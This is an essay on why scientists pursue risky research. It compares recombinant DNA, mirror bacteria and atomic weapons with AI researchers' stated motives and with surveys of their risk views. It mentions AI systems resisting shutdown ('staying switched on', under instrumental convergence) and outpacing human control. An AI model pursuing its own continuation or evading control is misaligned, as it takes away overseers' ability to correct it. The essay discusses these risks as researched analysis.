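Biologists managed to stop collectively thirty years later. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Other scientists warned that the bacterium might escape and infect people, and Berg shelved that part of the experiment.

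In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses. Researchers generally complied. The following February about 140 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. They agreed to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory for riskier work, and not to attempt the most dangerous experiments.

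The problem was extremely attractive. It opened up much of modern biology, and Berg shared a Nobel Prize for his part in it. Yet the people best placed to do the experiments called for the delay. This counts against the idea that scientists can't resist a technically sweet problem, but the sacrifice was modest, because the pause lasted months, applied to only some experiments, and ended with permission to do most of them. The scientists also had motives besides conscience. Lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they could be liable for accidents, and many feared that politicians would impose stricter rules if they didn't write their own.

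Some biologists draw the opposite lesson from the episode. The essay *Mirror Life* discusses an argument that people repeatedly called for bans on new technologies, from gene splicing to genetically modified crops, because they imagined catastrophes that never happened, while the benefits did arrive. Gene splicing did prove much safer than many had feared, but that doesn't show the precaution was foolish, because nobody knew it in 1974 and a pause of a few months let scientists find out more with little lost.

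### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but nature almost always uses the same one. Chemists can make some of the missing versions, which has led biologists to wonder whether they could build an entire bacterium from them. At a workshop in 2019, researchers looking for an ambitious project chose to pursue that idea. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," the synthetic biologist John Glass recalled in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The challenge was part of the appeal for Glass, who called it "an incredibly difficult project" that might reveal something about the origin of life.

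In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Recipients of the grant later signed a public warning against creating such cells. So did Glass and the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who had both hoped to help create mirror life.

The warning about mirror bacteria appeared in *Science* in December 2024 under the names of 38 researchers. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might go largely unnoticed. Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health that such organisms could resist many of the body's defences, and that scientists might be able to build them within 10 to 30 years. The signatories, listed in full in JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, include David Relman, a microbiologist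 and immunologist at Stanford, so the warning did not rest solely on the judgment of people who had wanted to build the organism.

*Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, published in The Scientist, acknowledged that free inquiry had produced many unforeseen benefits but asked colleagues not to pursue this line of research. Its signatories' change of mind looks like a revised estimate of *p*, and nothing suggests that they had come to find the problem boring.

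Glass's remark is also a recollection, made after he had changed his mind, and a change of mind sounds more dramatic if everyone was enthusiastic beforehand. But the grant, a record from the time, shows that scientists wanted to work on mirror life and had begun to get funding for it. This makes the mirror life case better documented than most of the Los Alamos stories.

It is less clear whether the stop will last. At a 2025 meeting marking fifty years since the Asilomar conference, participants issued a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a worldwide moratorium. In the same article, Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, complained that no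 immediate moratorium had followed.

The parts of a mirror cell are getting easier to make. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that laboratories had already built several of the foundations, including enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material. BBC Science Focus, which quotes the finding, lists "even just a curious scientist" among those who might one day make a mirror cell. WHO (2026) identifies complete mirror genomes and sets of mirror proteins as possible key steps towards a living organism. Research on single mirror molecules is already useful, so a ban that covered the early steps would block useful work. ECOticias' *Scientists warn that synthetic mirror bacteria could slip past natural defenses* (2026) reports that as of May 2026 no laboratory had made a mirror organism that could reproduce, and that many experts thought this was at least a decade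 away, so nobody has yet had to give up a mirror bacterium that was nearly finished.

### What made stopping possible

All of these scientists were strongly drawn to the problems they worked on, so that attraction alone cannot explain why some stopped and others didn't. Their circumstances differed in several ways at once.

| Case | Rival | Money and organisation | Distance from the goal | What scientists did |
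|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | Germany, until late 1944 | Army project, about 6,000 people at Los Alamos | Months | Almost all went on |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–51 | Soviet Union | Government weapons programme | No workable design until 1951 | Advisers opposed it, then changed their minds |
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Other university laboratories | Research grants, almost no industry yet | Experiments already possible | Paused some work, then resumed under rules |
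| Mirror bacteria, 2024–26 | No known project close to success | Small grants so far | Probably a decade or more | Prominent researchers argued against building them |

The lack of a rival clearly helps scientists stop, but Los Alamos shows it isn't sufficient. By the end of 1944 Germany was out of the race, and CERN Courier notes that people knew Japan lacked the resources to make atomic bombs. Few at the laboratory asked whether to continue. Scientists' beliefs about rivals also matter more than the truth. During the gene-splicing pause, the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a programme to apply the new biology to weapons. Western biologists might have found it much harder to agree on restraint if they had known.

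A small field makes agreement easier. Eleven people could start the gene-splicing pause because they included the field's leaders, and their colleagues knew and trusted them. Los Alamos was small enough for Wilson to hold a meeting, but those who attended could not have stopped the project because it belonged to the army. Financial interests also affect whether researchers can agree to stop. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit gene splicing, was started in 1976, the year after the Asilomar conference. If it had been founded five years earlier, some of the people at the conference would have had investors to answer to.

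Early warning may matter most when the motive is technical challenge. Mirror biologists renounced a distant possibility and could move on to other absorbing problems, including work on mirror molecules, whereas the Los Alamos physicists were months from an answer they had worked towards for years. This fits the earlier evidence that people become less willing to stop as they approach a goal. Gene splicing is a partial exception, since the scientists paused experiments they could already do, but they expected to resume soon. The four cases differ in so many respects that comparing them cannot show how much each condition contributed.

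Frontier AI resembles Los Alamos on most of these points, with rivals, enormous investment, and results that are always a few months away. But its researchers can object more openly, which favours restraint. Rotblat had to pretend that he was leaving because of his wife, whereas Jacob Coxon could resign from Anthropic and say publicly why he was leaving, and colleagues who stayed could say publicly that they agreed with him.

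## AI researchers' own accounts of why they kept going

Because AI researchers can describe their motives while the work is still going on, some of their testimony doesn't rely on decades-old memories. One of the field's founders has said that he kept going because discovery was too attractive to give up. Other researchers give different reasons. Yoshua Bengio, who gives the most detailed account, describes avoiding thoughts of the danger rather than accepting it.

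### The compulsive programmer

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had come to distrust his own field, gave an early description of the pull of computing. His *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (1976) describes young men who sat at consoles for 20 or 30 hours at a time and slept on cots near the machine. In his account, an ordinary professional programs to solve a problem, thinks about errors away from the computer, and moves on when the program works, while the compulsive programmer sees the problem mainly as a chance to interact with the computer.

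His excitement peaks when he cannot explain an error and the program seems to have "slipped from his control". If he believes he has found the cause just as his console time is running out, he takes "enormous risks", making one change after another without recording them and pleading for another minute. He can destroy weeks of his own work this way.

Weizenbaum's programmer pleads for another minute past the end time set by the computer centre, only because the answer feels close. This resembles moving a limit that was set in advance. But the programmer endangers only his own program, and Weizenbaum was describing a type of person he disliked and offered no interviews or counts.

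Weizenbaum also doubted that compulsive programmers were enjoying themselves. In an earlier magazine version of the argument, he wrote that the compulsive programmer seeks reassurance from the computer, "not pleasure", and compared him to a compulsive gambler (Weizenbaum, 1975). This compulsion is closer to obsessive passion, which kept some Quebec cyclists riding on icy roads, than to a love of hard problems. If Weizenbaum was right, a survey of how much researchers enjoy their work could miss those most likely to take risks.

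### Hinton and the sweetness of discovery

Geoffrey Hinton gave his best-known explanation for continuing his AI research in 2015, at a Royal Society meeting in London. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) recounts his conversation with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Hinton, who worked at Google, did not expect anyone to achieve AI before 2070, and he thought political systems would use it "to terrorize people". Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

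Hinton's remark supports the added-benefit route more directly than any other by a leading AI researcher. He named a harm without playing it down, set aside the respectable reasons for his work and gave the appeal of discovery as the real one. He was still doing the research, and the answer did not flatter him. He also believed that agencies such as the US National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology, so he did not see the harm as entirely in the distant future. However, he thought AI was at least 55 years away, by which time he would have been over 120. If he expected the worst harm only then, an appealing problem could easily outweigh it, especially since other people would have decades to prevent it. He also made the remark in casual conversation at a conference, and the reporter saw him smile awkwardly as he said it.

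By the spring of 2023 Hinton had left Google and was warning about AI. Metz wrote in the *New York Times* (*'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, 2023) that when people used to ask Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's line about technically sweet problems. "He does not say that anymore," Metz added. Because this was a borrowed line that Hinton used repeatedly, it may have been a way to end the conversation, so it is weaker evidence of his motives than it sounds.

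Hinton told Metz that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". Under the first section's go-ahead rule, this is a claim that his work added little to *p*, the probability of the loss. When he took up neural networks in 1972, few researchers believed in them, so few others were likely to do the same work. The excuse is more plausible for 2012, when he and two students built a system that could recognise objects in photographs.

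Geoffrey Hinton's scruples had changed his career once before he left Google. In the 1980s he moved from Carnegie Mellon University to Canada because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, which then funded most American AI research, but he kept working on the same problem. He went further in 2023, leaving Google after he became convinced that larger systems were surpassing the brain in some ways. The appeal of discovery did not keep him there once the danger seemed near, although at 75, with the discovery made, he had less to give up than a researcher of 30 would have had.

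### How Bengio kept feeling good about his work

In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, described how he avoided taking the danger seriously. He wrote that for most of his career, which began in 1986, his research was a pure pursuit of knowledge, "beautiful, but mostly detached from society". He read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Bengio understood the argument intellectually, but had "not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for him and his career. He continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

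He could do this without rejecting Russell's argument. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and he found it hard to feel threatened by the incompetent systems in his laboratory. He expected society to get large benefits long before any danger arrived. It also seemed difficult to design safeguards for machines nobody could yet describe. He was glad that some people studied AI safety and content to carry on with his own research.

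The expected date of human-level AI can greatly affect how risky the research seems. Suppose a researcher believes that human-level AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they see a 10% chance of building it within twenty years, they would put the risk of catastrophe in that period at about 1%. If they raise the chance of building it to 90%, their estimate of the risk rises to about 9%, although their opinion of how dangerous it would be hasn't changed. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument about danger and still keep *p* low by assuming a distant date, an assumption nobody in 2019 could check.

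ChatGPT made that assumption harder to keep. When OpenAI released it in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed, and he eventually put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. For more than two years he had been developing a training method that he hoped would supply the reasoning such systems lacked. That work made him see the goal as closer, and so more alarming, rather than making him cling to the project. He told TIME in August 2023 that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had "been actually building a bomb".

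In the essay, he explained the delay by people's need to think well of themselves. Most researchers want to see their work as good for society, and this belief motivates them. An argument that the work could be very destructive threatens both their self-respect and their motivation. Because it hurts to consider, they brush it aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments.

Bengio (2026) put it more bluntly three years later, in an open letter published by the news site Transformer on 8 October 2026. He wrote that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe so that he could "keep doing the work I loved". He used to tell himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time.

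These explanations differ slightly. The essay is mostly about Bengio protecting his belief that he was doing good. Someone with a tedious job at a charity would also hate to learn that the charity did harm, so if this was his motive, it may not have mattered how fascinating his research was. The letter comes closer to describing challenge motivation, though people can love their work for its usefulness as well as its difficulty. Bengio wrote the letter to persuade employees to leave frontier labs, and a confession from a fellow enthusiast would sway them more than a lecture.

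Money is less likely to explain Bengio's behaviour than that of most leading researchers. According to TIME, industry's higher salaries and larger computers had never tempted him away from academia. He still had a reputation to protect, but his is the prominent case least confounded by pay and company loyalty.

Bengio may also have judged himself too harshly, because many experts in the 2010s thought human-level AI was far off. In 2015 the median answer in Bostrom's poll of AI researchers, which The New Yorker called unscientific, was even odds of human-level AI by 2050. Bengio changed his mind within months of seeing strong evidence, while someone determined to rationalize his work might have held out for years. A better sign of bias is his admission that it had never even crossed his mind that some knowledge might be dangerous. Feynman described a similar lapse at Los Alamos after Germany's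 defeat.

Ordinary scientific caution could have had the same effect without any excitement. In his essay, Bengio quotes the physicist Leo Szilard's recollection of a disagreement with Enrico Fermi in 1939. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Playing down an unproven possibility is good practice when announcing a result but dangerous when deciding whether to prepare for a disaster. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni showed similar caution in 2015, when he told The New Yorker, "I am a scientist. Show me the evidence."

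Bengio wrote in 2023 that biases were probably still affecting his thinking. He now runs LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October 2026. His work and his sense of doing good now depend partly on the danger from AI being real, so the kind of bias that once lowered his estimate of that danger could now raise it.

### Fatalism at Anthropic

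Jacob Coxon's testimony is unusual because he did capabilities research. Before resigning from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of data. In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), a TIME interview reprinted in The Bhutanese, he said he had talked to many colleagues before leaving and found broad agreement that the industry was taking significant risks. He attributed their staying to an "atmosphere of almost resignation" rather than to excitement. They took it for granted that the race would continue, and thought the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible.

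He gave a slightly different reason in his resignation post. Nolan reported that he wrote that Anthropic's staff were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. Samuel Marks, who stayed at the company, also cited fear of less responsible competitors, as well as commercial pressure.

A fatalist thinks that joining in changes nothing, so the *p* added by taking part is close to zero. Someone who trusts Anthropic more than its rivals thinks that taking part makes catastrophe less likely, so for them the added *p* is negative. Either belief can help justify staying without any thrill, but fatalism only removes a reason to leave. A mathematician who thinks the race will end the same way regardless could just as well teach, so something else must make the job worth having, such as pay, friends, interest in the problem or the hope of making one's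 own part safer. Coxon mentioned that hope, and he said that at OpenAI many more people were there just for money or hadn't thought about the stakes.

Coxon didn't mention interest in the work, but this is weak evidence that it was unimportant. He was asking colleagues about a decision to quit over the possible end of humanity, and few people would tell a friend in that position that they were staying because the work was fun. He was also reporting other people's motives and did not say how many colleagues had given him this answer.

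He suspected that some of the reasoning was convenient. In Axios' *Scoop*, he said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. That would be motivated reasoning, though he did not say whether the motive was success, money or the next experiment. Bostrom had made a related complaint at the Royal Society in 2015, saying that people tended to think either that controlling AI was hopeless or that the problem would solve itself, and that both views implied nobody had to make an effort now.

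Coxon said he definitely regretted his own work, but that the world had looked very different three years earlier. He added that it takes time "to fully internalize emotionally" that there is a decent chance of the whole thing going wrong. Bengio had described the same delay in 2023. The rule in the first section uses one probability, *p*, but these accounts suggest that a person can have two, the one they give when asked and a lower one that guides what they do. The affect heuristic may explain this. If people judge danger largely by how they feel, an argument that changes their stated estimate but not their feelings may have little effect on their behaviour. A researcher could then sincerely state a frightening number and go back to work without having decided that the work was worth the danger.

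Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic equity makes his alarm more credible but doesn't make him a better judge of why his colleagues stayed.

### A sobering night at OpenAI

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) wrote that in mid-2023 his team got the first results that made them confident they could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. He and a colleague spent that night at the office. He wrote that they were trying to take in the "sobering fact" that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime, and wondering how to alert people, rather than thinking about the benchmark numbers, the products or the science.

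OpenAI spent the next three years developing such models. Pachocki says it chose this strategy because staying at the frontier of research was the only way to influence the effects of artificial general intelligence. He believes that to stay there now, OpenAI must work towards AI that improves itself. He considers defence the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, because people will need powerful, well-behaved AI to protect them from powerful AI that behaves badly. He also expects great benefits in medicine and science, but warns against using the need for defence as an excuse for recklessness.

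Pachocki's account does not fit a lowered estimate of the danger, since he wrote that nobody was prepared for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He argues that OpenAI's participation reduces the danger overall, which could be correct. He does not say that the pleasure of research outweighs the danger. But "the frontier" also has the most absorbing problems, so his strategic argument and a researcher's private wishes favor the same job. He was also writing as an executive, in an essay on his company's website that called for extreme caution, so he would have had little reason to mention enjoying the work, even if he did.

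Pachocki's essay contains evidence against the idea that OpenAI simply pursues whatever is most fascinating. He wrote that the company could make its models better at mathematics research but gives priority to self-improving AI and automated safety research, which he considers more urgent. But OpenAI had not neglected mathematics. Two days later, Axios reported, the company revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. And many AI researchers may find building a machine that does AI research even more attractive than mathematics.

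Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and says AI is "grown more than designed". Weizenbaum had criticised compulsive programmers for building systems without an overall theory and understanding the parts only piecemeal, by experiment. He saw this as a bad programmer's habit, but it is now the normal way to do frontier research, so researchers regularly encounter the kind of mystery that most excited those programmers.

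### Researchers who see no conflict

Researchers who think the benefits justify the work can enjoy it without having to explain themselves. At the 2015 Royal Society meeting, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind described his company's mission as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, use it to solve everything else." According to The New Yorker, he hoped to build artificial scientists that could help with climate change, disease and poverty. In that plan, the hardest and most interesting problem is also the most useful one. A researcher who believes in it never has to choose between interest and duty, so we can't tell from their career which matters more to them.

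Josh Batson of Anthropic and Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 how absorbing the work is, but they were explaining their long hours, not why they accepted a danger. Unlike testimony from researchers who have left, their remarks confirm that the attraction is strong among people still doing the work. They don't show whether it affects those people's judgment of risk. Researchers who sincerely believe the risks are small would have difficulty noticing if their enthusiasm had helped convince them.

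### Which route each account supports

| Account | Reason given for going on | Closest route |
|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum on compulsive programmers, 1976 | The answer seems one more attempt away | Moved limit, but only the programmer's own work is at risk |
| Hinton, 2015 | Discovery is "too sweet" | Added benefit |
| Hinton, 2023 | Somebody else would have done it | None; little added danger |
| Bengio, 2023 and 2026 | The danger seemed remote, and he loved the work | Lowered estimate |
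| Coxon on his colleagues, 2026 | The race will happen anyway | None; little added danger |
| Pachocki, 2026 | Influence at the frontier, defence and benefits | None; taking part reduces danger |

The evidence for a lowered estimate is the most detailed, but nearly all of it comes from one man. The evidence for added benefit is a single sentence from Hinton and his habit of quoting Oppenheimer. No AI researcher in this group describes setting a limit at which to stop and then raising it as the goal came near. This doesn't show that it never happens, because none of them reports having set a personal limit at all. Bengio, for example, had no rule in 2019 to reconsider if a machine mastered language within five years. ChatGPT would have triggered such a rule, and he might have spent fewer months adjusting.

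The reasons in the table that don't involve thrill can also be both true and convenient. A researcher may be right that rivals would build the same model, and still accept that argument faster than they would accept an equally good argument for leaving. A statement of reasons doesn't reveal this, so an investigator would need to see how the researcher treats evidence on each side.

### Why these witnesses are hard to trust

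The best-known accounts are a poor guide to what is typical in a lab. Journalists wanted to talk to Hinton, Bengio and Coxon largely because all three had changed their minds. A researcher who judged the danger acceptable years ago and still does is a less dramatic subject. Publicity also depends on timing. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) noted that people more senior than Coxon had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, and suggested that the difference this time was the message's reach and the political moment.

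People who change their minds also have to explain their earlier views. Bengio could say that he had made a reasonable forecast that turned out to be wrong, or that he had deceived himself because he loved his work. The second explanation makes a better warning to others and lets him treat his present view as the clear-sighted one. A researcher who still works at a lab has the opposite incentive, to describe staying as responsible. Hinton's 2015 remark is short, but it is valuable evidence because he was neither defending his work nor apologising for it.

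Motivated reasoning is especially hard to report because it works only while the person doesn't notice it. If researchers realised that they believed the danger was remote only because they wanted to continue, they would find it difficult to keep believing it. Honest descriptions of motivated reasoning will therefore come almost entirely from people who think they have escaped it. If asked directly, a researcher who is still affected would sincerely argue that the danger is remote.

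## Interviews and surveys of AI researchers, and the rival motives they report

The AI researchers who make headlines have usually resigned or changed their minds. Anonymous interviews can also reach researchers who have done neither, and surveys can reach thousands of them. These studies find widespread concern about AI. When researchers explain why they keep working on it, they mostly cite its benefits or say the race would continue without them. But few studies have asked how much they enjoy hard problems, so the near-absence of that motive from the results is weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

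### Twenty-five researchers on AI that improves AI

Field and colleagues found seven of their 25 interviewees through their papers on self-improving AI or related subjects, eight through their contributions to relevant conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Each spoke anonymously for 40 to 60 minutes. Eighteen of the researchers described the automation of AI research as a danger that would make other dangers worse, and 17 feared that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

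Every interviewee then working at a frontier lab said that colleagues regularly discussed these scenarios, and one praised the company's leaders for encouraging it. Most of these lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The few interviewees who expressed little concern were largely academics. One PhD student said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

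These interviews suggest that people at the labs worry more than academics, the opposite of what we would expect if absorption in the work made it seem safer. Absorption could still lower their estimates of the danger. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself soon has reason to find the work both thrilling and frightening. A lab researcher could therefore underestimate the danger and still rate it higher than a professor who doubts that the technology will work. A fair test would compare people who expect the same progress but differ in how much they love the job.

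One former lab researcher said the labs were confident because people there had watched years of rapid progress and seen one argument after another for why it would stall turn out to be false. That experience is a good reason to expect more progress, but it could also teach researchers to dismiss critics in general, including those who warn about harm rather than predict failure.

The interviewers also asked about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if AI crosses them, and opinion was divided. A forecaster at a nonprofit thought that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. A researcher at a frontier lab expected AI to reach some thresholds and prove "not that big of a deal", so that any fixed line would look silly in hindsight. That may well be right, but anyone who believes it already has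 an argument for moving a limit when AI reaches it. A former lab researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", a description that also fits a two o'clock turnaround time on Everest.

The counts are approximate. Field devised the categories alone and used the AI model Claude to classify people's positions on some questions.

### Concern in principle

For an earlier survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% replied, giving a sample of 111. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Agreeing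 that researchers should be concerned also doesn't show how much danger a person would accept.

Safety researchers were much less likely to think the risks were overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The gap is large, but the published averages are consistent with a sample of only seven safety researchers and fourteen people in industry, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. People who think the risks are overstated are also unlikely to choose a career in safety, so the gap cannot show that doing capabilities research makes anyone complacent.

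Field suggested that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. About 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew more about it were less inclined to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and it could arise because people who are already worried read more about safety. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings and one an ordinary news story, and found little change in their opinions. This doesn't refute the explanation, because a few minutes' reading doesn't make someone familiar with the subject.

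Another pattern in the survey could reflect motivated reasoning. Respondents who wanted artificial general intelligence soon tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (an average of 3.4), while those who wanted it never to be built tended to disagree (1.8). People eager to build it may believe they could turn it off because that belief is comforting. But people who already believe this have less reason to wait, which would produce the same pattern without any bias.

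### Experts and the public

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults the same questions in 2024 for the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11% were more excited and 51% more concerned. Public opinion had changed little by June 2026, when Pew Research Center (2026) found 9% more excited and 52% more concerned. No known expert survey from 2026 repeats the question.

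The affect heuristic may not fully explain the gap. People who like AI more also seem to fear it less, as the heuristic predicts, but a general liking for AI should make every danger seem smaller, and the experts' concern varied from one danger to another.

| Share extremely or very concerned about | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
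| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Job loss | 25% | 56% |

Neither knowledge nor self-interest explains the results well on its own. Knowledge may explain why the experts were as worried as everyone else about errors and bias, which they see in their own work. It explains their calm about jobs and human connection less convincingly, because knowing how a model works reveals little about either. Self-interest might explain some of that calm, since 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Among the experts, 53% of men but only 30% of women were more excited than concerned, and a difference in technical knowledge is unlikely to account for that gap.

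*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) came closer to separating risk perception from risk tolerance. In the survey, 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public each rated the likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value of 15 short scenarios from a list of 71, which included AI creating many jobs and AI regarding humans as a threat. Experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging overall value.

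Compared with the public, the experts seem to have seen less risk, which is a difference in perception in the first section's terms, and to have given risk less weight, which resembles a difference in tolerance. But they were academics rather than frontier lab staff, and calling a scenario good on balance is easier than deciding to bring it about. People who know more about AI also do not always see less risk. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier.

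*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger survey, covering only researchers, with more than 4,000 respondents. A team at University College London collected the responses in summer 2024, according to its first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Tech Brew (2025), apparently using the same survey, reported that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and only 9% thought the reverse. Misinformation was the most common worry, named by 77%. Karanam, a member of the team, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". If most AI researchers think the technology does more good than harm, their decision to work on it needs no special explanation, unlike that of the smaller group who expect something terrible and stay.

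Some of that group may appear in the survey reported in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026). Of the 76 academics and industry professionals who answered in 2025, 46% thought AI's current effect on society was negative and 51% expected it to be negative in future. These shares may be far from typical, because Loakman and Lin recruited through mailing lists, social media and industry contacts. Still, a belief that AI is harmless can't explain why these critics stay in the field. Loakman and Lin suggest that they may hope to steer it towards something better, but they didn't ask respondents about this. Practitioners were also more willing than the public to accept harm to others. 31% favoured letting companies train models on copyrighted work without the owner's consent, compared with 4% of the public.

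### What lab researchers say off the record

Jasmine Sun, a writer who documents the beliefs of Silicon Valley's AI community, has asked researchers at frontier labs about their motives. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Sun described hour-long, off-the-record conversations with them. When asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all said they had no idea, because they expected AI to displace a great many jobs within a few years. Some also thought there was something like a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone. Sun then asked why they were building it, and whether that felt dissonant.

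The researchers most often said that if AI goes well, it could end disease, make goods very cheap and free people from demeaning work, and that these benefits were worth some disruption and risk. Others believed that somebody was bound to build AI. They reasoned that if Anthropic dropped out, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on, so a worried researcher might as well stay, try to make the technology safer and get a financial stake in the future.

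Sun also met a few prominent people in the wider AI community who didn't much mind whether humans stayed in charge. One was far more interested in what AIs would do with each other in 1,000 years than in what would happen to humans next year. This puts curiosity ahead of people's welfare, and nothing in Sun's account comes closer to challenge motivation. But this person wanted to see what happens, which is different from wanting to solve a hard problem.

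Sun's question, like Coxon's conversations with colleagues, may have discouraged people from mentioning the appeal of the work. Sun doesn't say how many people took part, and some were friends. But they were speaking privately, and some said they wanted money, which is hardly easier to admit than curiosity. That they didn't mention challenge is modest evidence that it is not the first reason researchers think of.

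### Pay and equity

Each of the motives Sun heard could keep a worried researcher at work, and so could enjoyment of the challenge, but they differ in what would make the researcher stop. The go-ahead rule in the first section counts pay, like enjoyment, as an added private benefit. But people who stay for the money would likely accept dull work as readily as absorbing work at the same salary, and many would likely leave once they had enough. People who stay for the challenge would likely take a pay cut to work on a better problem and keep working after they were rich.

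A pause on full pay would help to distinguish financial motives from curiosity. Employees would lose no money unless a rival's progress reduced the value of their shares, but anyone who badly wanted to see the result would be frustrated. OpenAI's two-week training pause in July 2026 might have provided such evidence, but no known account describes how its researchers felt about it.

Money attracts people to the labs. A doctoral student at Berkeley told Sun that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early to take lab jobs. Sun linked such moves to a fear that people without shares in a frontier lab will have no economic power once AI does most work. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, Dario Amodei has worried about recruits joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. Axios also found that top researchers care about computing power, influence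 over what their company builds, and freedom to pursue the technical approach they prefer. Someone who loves the problem would be expected to want that freedom, but computing power and influence would appeal just as much to someone who wanted status or wanted to make AI safer.

### Competition, and the thought that someone else will build it

Researchers who keep going because of rivals should become more cautious when their lab has a comfortable lead, and they should welcome a pause that binds every lab. Those driven by the challenge itself would dislike the pause no matter how many labs joined it. Pachocki's call for binding rules on all labs therefore fits competition better than challenge as a motive, provided he would follow those rules. The two motives can also reinforce each other, because a race makes a problem more exciting.

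Competition can push a lab forward even if its researchers don't feel competitive. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that many researchers worry mainly about superintelligence, while their employers have to "raise another $20 billion every year" and show investors growing revenue. On rivalry between countries, a Chinese professor told the same interviewers in 2025 that Chinese companies were focused on applications and just wanted to make money. This is only one person's impression, but it is worth checking, because researchers who cite China as the reason for haste would have less reason to hurry if China isn't racing.

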